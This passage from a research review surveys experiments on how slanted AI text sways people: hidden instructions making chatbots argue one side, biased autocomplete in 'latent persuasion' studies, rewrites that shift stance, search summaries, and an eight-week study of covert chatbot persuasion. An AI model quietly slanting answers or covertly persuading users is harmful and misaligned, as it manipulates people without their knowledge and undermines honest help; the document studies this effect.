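Finally, Laenen notes that when researchers contact the same people again days, weeks or months later, a frame's influence has usually declined unless something has repeated it. Repetition also weakened a correction in an experiment on the rumour that American health reform would create "death panels" to decide which elderly patients should live. The correction had less effect on people who then answered a question repeating the rumour than on people who answered an irrelevant question. One slanted answer from a chatbot may therefore wear off quickly, while similar answers over months could keep renewing the effect.

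### Style or content

Many of these experiments don't show whether readers responded to the emphasis itself or to the facts and arguments that usually come with it. Otieno and colleagues describe an experiment in which von Sikorski and Schierl tried to separate the two. One group read a report about a disabled athlete that emphasised his performance, another read one that emphasised his dependence on public support, and a third read a version containing the information from both. The third group's attitudes fell between those of the other two, which suggests that part of the apparent framing effect came from information that the one-sided versions left out.

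The ladybug experiment shows that a frame can still have some effect when the main text is identical. Otieno and colleagues tested what students had learned from the shared core article. Students who read it with an emotional or personal opening and ending learned more from it than those who read the neutral version, but their knowledge was more lopsided. The opening seems to have influenced which parts of the article they took in.

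Kamoen, van de Pol and colleagues (2019), in *Issue framing in online voting advice applications*, tested whether a short header above a political statement changes how people respond to it. They worked with Kieskompas, a Dutch website that asks people for their opinions and tells them which party agrees with them most. Before the 2014 local election in Utrecht, the site randomly showed visitors different versions of its questionnaire. A statement about raising parking charges, for instance, appeared under the header "Nature and environment", under "Transportation" or under no header. The researchers expected themes associated with left-wing parties to draw more left-wing answers, and right-wing themes more right-wing ones. Instead, in data from 27,404 users, both kinds of header led to more left-wing answers than no header, and only among people with less education and political interest.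 Kamoen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that emphasis has very limited effects once researchers control for the amount and content of the information.

A language model can help with this problem because it can present similar arguments in several ways to thousands of people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to argue against participants' existing opinions, on immigration with 1,862 Americans and on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. They assigned participants at random to one of four treatments or to a comparison group:

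- one general message
- one message tailored to the participant's background and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling in which the model draws out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

To check that only the presentation differed, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, then compared the summaries by meaning. The arguments largely overlapped across the four treatments and differed as expected between the liberal and conservative texts.

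Participants moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the position GPT-4 argued for. Tailoring and conversation added no clear benefit over the single general message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. Theories of persuasion had predicted the opposite ranking, with the interview as the strongest treatment. GPT-4 supplied no arguments of its own in the interviews, so their weak effect fits the view that the arguments caused most of the persuasion.

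But the evidence for that view is indirect. Argyle and colleagues did not compare strong and weak arguments for the same position in the same style. They varied tailoring and interaction, but not the main devices in a slanted essay, which are loaded words, the order of the arguments and the space each one gets. Each participant had only one exchange of a few minutes at most, and the researchers caution that longer or repeated conversations might work differently. The exchange was also an open attempt to persuade, which a reader who asks a general question about human rights may not expect.

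If content does matter most, it is often reasonable for readers to be influenced by a frame. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing is an unavoidable part of communication, and that its effects are a sensible response to messages that convey different information. Someone who learns from the duties answer that many states ignore the treaties they sign has a good reason to think less of those treaties. But the answer omits the evidence that treaties improve conduct in some countries. More neutral wording would make either sample answer fairer, but an answer that still presented the same arguments would probably keep most of its influence.

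## Experiments with people who read or write with slanted AI text

Most of the framing experiments described so far used texts written by researchers or journalists. In more recent ones, a language model wrote the text, and participants read it, discussed it with the model or wrote alongside it. Their opinions usually moved towards the slant. Shifts reported in standard deviations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, but these numbers depend heavily on what the researchers compared the slanted text with.

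### Summaries of history

In their history experiment, Shu and colleagues tested deliberately slanted summaries as well as the default GPT-4o ones, which left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did. For the slanted summaries, they gave GPT-4o a set of liberal or conservative opinions based on survey data and had it describe the same two events from that perspective while keeping the facts accurate.

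| Summary | Average opinion (5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers about as far to the left as the deliberately conservative ones moved them to the right. The deliberately liberal summaries had twice the effect of the default ones.

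Both events were protests for causes that the American left generally supports. The researchers also checked GPT-4o's summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and again found mostly liberal framing. But no participants read those summaries, so the researchers did not measure their effect.

Wikipedia may have its own slant, and its summaries also included different facts from GPT-4o's, so the result combines the effects of emphasis and information.

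The evidence for an effect of the default summaries looks weaker when the results are split by readers' politics, because these summaries had no significant effect on liberal, moderate or conservative readers taken separately. Liberal summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. Conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservative readers, who moved 0.17 points.

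One explanation is that the groups were too small. If readers were divided evenly, each comparison had about 160 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.2 points but not one of 0.1. However, Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, and found moderate support for no effect. Another possible explanation is that slightly more liberals happened to receive the default summaries. That would raise the overall average without changing anyone's mind, and the difference would disappear when comparing readers with similar politics. The evidence that deliberately liberal framing changes readers' views is therefore much stronger than the evidence that GPT-4o's default framing does.

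### Summaries above search results

Search engines now often place an AI summary on the same page as its sources, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the summary's emphasis. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned to a topic saw the same twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

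About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had GPT-4o write each summary using only the headlines and snippets on the page, and told it to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The favourable summary of raw milk, for example, covered digestion, allergies, the immune system and nutrients. It left out the dangerous bacteria, which readers could still find in the results below.

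The table gives the shift towards the summary's position, compared with people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits (SD) | Summary of harms (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Views on policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation equaled a little under 0.4 points on the six-point attitude scale. People who read opposing summaries of the same results ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

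Summaries of harms also influenced what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits reliably changed only their attitudes. Someone can come to think raw milk is healthier and still not want to drink it or change the law. However, the difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself statistically significant, so it may partly be due to chance.

Summaries affected attitudes more when placed at the top instead of in the middle, by 0.17 SD for summaries of harms and a non-significant 0.10 SD for summaries of benefits. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. Xu and colleagues attribute the effect on attitudes to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives.

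In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a shopping experiment. They asked 278 people to judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and varied whether participants saw an AI summary or individual customer reviews first. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, although the summaries sometimes influenced them more. People may therefore be poor judges of how much a summary affects them.

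In the search experiment, favourable summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI. Xu and colleagues measured familiarity and trust after participants had seen the page, so the summary may have affected those answers too.

Since everyone could read the same information on the page, the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of emphasis. But people spent about the same time on the page with or without a summary, so those who read the summary probably spent less time on the results, and some may have missed the opposing evidence. The topics are also largely about health risks, so a reader who becomes more worried about bacteria in raw milk may have changed a factual belief but not their values.

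### Conversations with a slanted model

People can question a chatbot and ask for the other side, which they cannot do with a fixed summary. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this protects them from the chatbot's slant. In the study, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats chatted with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a comparison group talked to a neutral version. Participants could write what they liked but had to send at least three messages, and they sent five on average.

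In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political topics before and after chatting with the model. One was a topic that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is available in a few American states and is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The other was one that liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife. Most people used the model like a search engine. About 81% opened by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

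The slant influenced people even when it went against their party. On the conservative topics, Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more supportive than those who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the conservative model did not differ detectably from the comparison group, perhaps because they already agreed with it. The liberal model reduced support for the conservative topics in both parties, and the conservative model did the same for the liberal topics.

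Fisher and colleagues report these effects as log-odds. The coefficient for Democrats who discussed a conservative topic with the conservative model was 0.98, which means the model multiplied the odds of a larger shift to the right by e^0.98, or about 2.7. On liberal topics, it multiplied those odds by about 4 in both parties. These effects are large, but their exact size is very uncertain because each combination of party and model had only about 50 people.

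On the liberal topics, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral model had already moved both parties to the left. That shift could be evidence of latent slant or a reasonable response to learning what the topics were. Someone who hears for the first time that the Lacey Act restricts trade in poached animals may well approve of it. A comparison group that read a plain encyclopedia entry would have helped separate the two explanations.

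In the other task, participants acted as mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They discussed their plan with the model, then submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for Democrats who talked to the conservative model and Republicans who talked to the liberal one.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
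|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Across both parties and both slants, 12 of the 16 comparisons with the neutral model were statistically significant. But 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, so the influence on them came partly from advice they had requested. This makes the result less informative about the effect of a slanted explanation.

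Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in each conversation about the budget, such as repetition or an appeal to authority, and the aspects of the issue that came up. The liberal, conservative and neutral models used similar techniques but emphasized different aspects. For example, the conservative model's messages mentioned citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's mentioned an equitable society and vulnerable residents. Much of the slant was therefore emphasis framing, even though the researchers had told the models which side to take.

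Afterwards, 54% of the participants who talked to a slanted model recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that the slant influenced these participants less than the others, though they had too few participants to rule out a modest difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less influenced in some comparisons. Something else about them may explain this result, because the researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of AI.

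### Writing with a slanted assistant

AI autocomplete in email programs and word processors suggests how a sentence might continue, and writers can accept the model's words as their own with a keystroke. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that much of the later work builds on.

Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had given hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a participant paused, a suggestion soon appeared, which they could accept word by word. The researchers call the influence "latent persuasion" because writers may not notice it.

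Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People who wrote without help were slightly critical of social media, calling it bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. With the favourable assistant, participants were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Each assistant shifted the opinions in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations.

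The writers' own opinions shifted less than half as much. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 SD.

The gap between the posts and the survey suggests that some people accepted text from the assistant that they did not fully believe. Convenience was part of the reason, since the assistant had the largest effect on the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it still shifted the posts of those who took four to six minutes by 0.34 SD. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% wholly from the assistant, and about a quarter of them accepted none of its text.

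Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant supported their own view, only 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it contradicted their view, that figure was 30%, but more than half still called the assistant balanced.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain the change in opinion. If the assistant had persuaded people one argument at a time, its effect should have grown over the course of a post, but it was already present in the first sentence. This evidence is only indirect, because the comparison group saw neither the AI's arguments nor its suggestions, and so the experiment could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of writing with the assistant.

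### The same arguments as a list

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, separated these effects by giving some people the arguments without the assistant. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing without suggestions.

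Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the autocomplete assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. A list of the AI's arguments had a weaker effect. Since both groups had access to the arguments, the extra influence must have come from how people encountered them. This may be partly because writers pay more attention to suggestions, which appear mid-sentence just as they are wondering what to say next, than to a list they can skim.

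Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions, so the shift did not require copying the AI's words. Because these participants chose not to accept suggestions, the researchers could not compare them with a matching random group. In the social media experiment, however, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, participants who accepted nothing probably already disliked testing more than average, and comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would understate how much their opinions shifted.

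The lead researcher, Sterling Williams-Ceci, told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, but mentioned several possibilities. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written because the mismatch feels uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may also infer their opinion from their own text, as they might infer another author's. Or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. This last explanation matches the concept of accessibility in framing research, and it most easily accounts for why people who accepted none of the suggestions also changed their opinions.

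The second experiment had a stronger design because the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. They assigned 1,097 people to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas). GPT-4 leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and felons' voting rights, according to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026). Participants who used the AI assistant moved towards its positions, while the comparison group's opinions did not change. Because the slant ran in both political directions, the effect cannot be due to one side having better arguments.

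As in the earlier experiment, most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers therefore warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift.

The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have reduced the effect of misinformation. Warnings may work better against misinformation because they give people a false claim to reject, whereas each suggestion from a slanted assistant may be a good point. A writer who knows that the assistant leans one way still has to work out which arguments are missing. The experiment may also have missed a small benefit from the warnings, since the 1,097 participants were spread over four topics and several conditions.

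### When AI rewrites a finished text

A model that polishes a finished text can change the whole argument at once, whereas autocomplete lets the writer judge each phrase as it appears. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, researchers at the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam had nine models turn human-written texts on 13 topics into social media posts, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

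Automatic classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the rewrite. The bias is the second score minus the first, so a post that went from 0.60 to 0.68 has a bias of 0.08 in favour. The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. The models still consistently shifted the remaining posts in favour of gun control, the legalisation of marijuana and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty, according to Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*.

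When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts on six topics, it made them more favourable to every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the change may come from a general tendency to sound positive rather than a political slant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives some support to this idea. In essays about self-driving cars, human revisions typically changed the amount of language associated with any given emotion by less than 5%. AI revisions made the essays more emotional overall, increasing positive sentiment by 37% to 54% and negative sentiment by 24% to 38%.

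A model's stated opinions poorly predict how it will edit. In the Oxford and Potsdam research, the correlation between the opinion a model expressed on a topic and the bias it added was only 0.41. For example, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but tended to make posts about it less favourable.

Rewriting can also change which values a text appeals to. In *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) collected 218 comments that people in India and the United States wrote about same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4 rewrote each comment to make it more constructive. The researchers then used a standard list from psychology to label the values in both versions. The table gives the share of labelled passages that expressed each value.

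| Value | Human comment | GPT-4 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, justice and tolerance ("universalism") | 33.3% | 44.6% |
| Concern for others' welfare ("benevolence") | 9.6% | 18.8% |
| Order and stability ("security") | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| Following rules ("conformity") | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The change was greatest for opponents of same-sex marriage. Appeals to tradition fell from 27.4% to 8% of the passages in their comments, and appeals to universalism rose from 19.5% to 47.3%. One Indian participant argued that marriage is meant for having children and that legalising same-sex marriage would harm Indian culture. GPT-4 turned this into a rebuttal, writing that many heterosexual couples have no children and that legalisation "merely extends the legal rights" of marriage to everyone. When such changes in values occurred in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, the stance also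 became more neutral or supportive in 89% of cases.

The instructions may have caused some of this. The researchers usually asked for a comment that was respectful, balanced and likely to promote understanding, rather than a faithful edit. A hostile remark about Muslims cannot become respectful without changing. However, GPT-4 also had each writer's stance to work from, and it could have stated the case for traditional marriage politely. It mostly left supporters' values unchanged.

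Other participants compared the two versions without knowing that AI had written one. They saw only comments by people from their own country who shared their stance. Among Americans, 68.4% of those who supported same-sex marriage thought the AI version better reflected their values, while 56.9% of opponents chose the human version. The rewrites therefore reflected supporters' values better than opponents', even though the instruction was the same for both.

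In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that writers often accept AI text that distorts how readers see them. They had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, then asked 11,091 readers to judge the writers. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. Writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. When the researchers trained a system to favour less distorted text, users were less willing to accept what it wrote.

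In a further test with 8,798 people, Röttger and colleagues found that AI writing persuaded readers more when it distorted the writer's opinion more. So a slant can influence people who never use AI, through posts that appear to come from other people.

### From one post to a whole network

The Oxford and Potsdam researchers used a mathematical model to estimate what happens when many people's posts pass through the same AI. In the model, each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1. At every step, people combine their original opinion with the opinions that others appear to hold:

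new opinion = λ × (original opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average opinion in others' posts)

Here λ is a person's stubbornness. The AI changes each opinion x before others see it:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The symbol ν stands for the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m determines how strongly the AI pulls other opinions towards ν. A smaller m means a stronger pull.

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, that ν is 0.8 and that m is 0.9 (all invented numbers). The first edited post then expresses an opinion of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03. If λ is 0.2, opinions eventually settle at the value that satisfies:

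x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08)

This gives x ≈ 0.586. The group has moved by 0.086, nearly three times the change in the first post, because people respond to edited posts and the AI then edits their responses. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who never changes their mind. Small biases also grew this way in their simulations with data from real social networks.

The calculation shows how amplification could happen, but nobody has observed it in a real population. In the example, every post passes through the same AI and no writer corrects the result. The effect would be weaker if people used different models, edited the drafts or ignored political posts. LinkedIn offered an AI button for improving posts for more than two years but has since withdrawn it.

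A single instruction from a platform can also slant an AI's answers. Wachter and colleagues also recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, where the chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts, and tested it on posts about abortion. Grok's context supported posts against abortion more often than posts for abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to one that told Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". That instruction does not mention abortion, so X may not have foreseen this effect.

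### What the comparison groups show

The experiments on readers and writers used very different comparison groups.

| Study | Comparison group | What else differed besides emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Read Wikipedia | Choice of facts, style |
| Xu and colleagues | Saw the same search results without a summary | Repetition, attention to the results |
| Fisher and colleagues | Chatted with a neutral model | Facts and arguments, direct advice |
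| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote alone | Arguments, help with writing |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Wrote alone | Arguments, help with writing |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote alone | Timing, attention, help with writing |

The search experiment is the best test of emphasis because the summaries repeated information that was already on the page. In the writing experiment, the comparison with a list of roughly the same arguments shows that writing with an assistant adds to their influence. It doesn't test emphasis, because both groups received a one-sided case.

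Most of these experiments also tested prompted slant, in which researchers told the model to take a side, often very firmly. Xu and colleagues, for example, asked for summaries that mentioned only harms. A chatbot's default answer usually covers both sides, so its effect is probably smaller. Only Shu and colleagues set out to measure how a default answer changes readers' opinions, and this is their least secure result.

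None of the experiments tested a broad question of value, such as how important human rights are. A direct test could give three groups of readers the same ten considerations for and against giving rights priority, in the same neutral language. The first group's version would open with protection from abuse and spend most of its length on it, the second's would do the same with duties and sovereignty, and the third's would give each consideration equal space. A fourth group would read nothing. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of order and space alone, and comparing the last two would show whether even the balanced version changed readers' views.

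## How much influence remains in ordinary use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers made sure everyone in the test group saw the slanted text. Ordinary users choose what to ask a chatbot, and most of what they ask has nothing to do with politics. How far a slant shifts public opinion therefore depends on how many people see it, how strongly it affects each of them, and how long the effect lasts.

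### When a model argues openly

Studies of overt persuasion, in which a model openly argues for a position, show roughly how far AI can move people under favourable conditions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 models and 707 political statements. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across the versions tested, these conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation.

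A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but they used an older model and far fewer participants.

Much of the persuasion seems to come from facts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, and the most effective one told the model to present facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's own moral values was less persuasive than the bare instruction. Across the eight approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

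The emphasis on facts also made some models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones.

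The false claims themselves do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A one-sided conversation might therefore be about as persuasive if every claim in it were true.

Opinions about famous politicians are much harder to change than opinions about obscure proposals. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100, and the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the gaps were 10.0 and 9.9 points. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic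 drugs, the gap was 22.7 points among 193 people without extreme views. Each gap is between groups whose models argued for opposite sides, so a single model would have moved people less.

Secondary accounts of the American result differ. Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump and that Trump voters moved 2.3 points towards Harris, while Bailey and Torres (2025) give 3.9 points for Trump voters. Lin and colleagues' published regression fits Bailey and Torres's account better, because the gap between the two models was wider among people who had favoured Trump.

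Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts by telling some models not to use any. The gap shrank from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 points in Poland.

Results from newer models complicate this explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and found that telling the models to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. They also note that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally, so the Canadian and Polish results may overstate the importance of facts.

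The same experiments compared the models with real campaign advertising. Conversations with the models raised support for in-state college tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The models had more time to persuade people than the video did, and wrote a median of 614 words per conversation.

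All these effects come from people who had agreed to take part in a study and spent several minutes on one political topic. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics. A referee for an earlier version of that work, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, added that people willing to spend time talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would keep up such demanding conversations by choice.

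### Eight weeks with a quietly slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people while they use it for other things. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and image features, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for at least four weeks before the main experiment began. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

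- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income

The hidden instructions deliberately let the chatbot raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. It could argue its position in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. For example, a user who asked about losing work to automation might read near the end of the reply that basic income is one possible remedy, or that it would be a costly mistake.

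The researchers chose basic income because they expected people to be easy to persuade on it. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, it has supporters in both parties, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work.

In the final survey, 2,566 participants answered three questions about basic income. The table gives the average shift towards the side the chatbot argued for. The last row counts only support for a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a proposal on a ballot.

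| Measure | Eight weeks of quiet remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a yes/no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of quiet remarks. The plausible range for the effect of the remarks is zero to 0.069 SD. That effect was statistically significant when the researchers tested only for movement in the expected direction, but the one-point change in the vote could easily be due to chance.

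### Why the remarks had so little effect

The models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate test before the launch, a single open conversation shifted online participants' views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

A more obvious problem is that many participants never saw the argument. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the first group to see basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss. By the end, 60% of the first group had seen at least one mention, but the chatbot had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

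The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole group, including people whose chatbot never argued about basic income, so it understates the effect on those who did meet the argument. A mention also counts for little unless the chatbot takes its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people the argument reached:

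0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This correction assumes that the instructions had no effect on people who never encountered the argument, which seems safe. The corrected effect is twice the uncorrected one but only about a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the difference.

The remarks were also short. In conversations where basic income came up, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words in the open conversations. Remarks against basic income often acknowledged its benefits before expressing doubts, which probably weakened the remarks further.

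The researchers used participants' conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to make its argument. The third of participants predicted to give the most openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

The effect may have faded within days. It was 0.099 SD among participants who had a conversation where basic income could naturally come up in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. This pattern is only suggestive because the groups were not randomly selected, and people who talk about money or work every day may differ from other users in many ways.

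Users had some awareness of the slant. On five-point scales, people with the slanted chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for being biased than people with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks. Participants had learned from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

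### A slanted answer on the subject people asked about

The remarks about basic income appeared in conversations about other topics, whereas a person who asks how important human rights are gets a whole answer on that subject. Velez and colleagues came closer to this second situation in a smaller experiment on the same service.

For about a week in July 2026, before the test of basic income, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had randomly assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of it. One had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms, while the other was instructed to give both sides roughly equal weight. The comparison group therefore had a balanced conversation about the same subject, unlike those in most earlier experiments on slanted AI text.

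Among the 2,922 people who answered that week's survey, those who had the slanted version were on average 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than those who did not. This difference is about the same size as the effects of slanted summaries and writing assistants on people's opinions. Three weeks later, it had fallen to 0.101 SD.

The average covers five statements, and the slant affected responses to some much more than others. The table shows how far responses moved in the direction the chatbot argued, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark shifts too large to attribute to chance.

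| Statement | During the test | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists agree that social media harms mental health | 0.19* | 0.08* |
| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | 0.18* | 0.13* |
| Social media does more good than harm for mental health | 0.07* | 0.05 |
| Social media helps people stay in touch | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Children under 16 should be banned from social media | 0.05 | 0.06 |

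The biggest changes were in beliefs about harm and about what scientists think, which are largely factual. A fact-checker would have had reason to look into this case, because some participants apparently came away with a different idea of the scientific evidence. Participants' overall view of social media moved less than half as far as these beliefs, and their opinions on a ban for children did not detectably change. This suggests that a slanted answer can change what people believe about a subject without much changing their view of what should be done. Each estimate has a margin of error of nearly 0.08 SD, though, so a small effect on opinions about the ban may have gone undetected.

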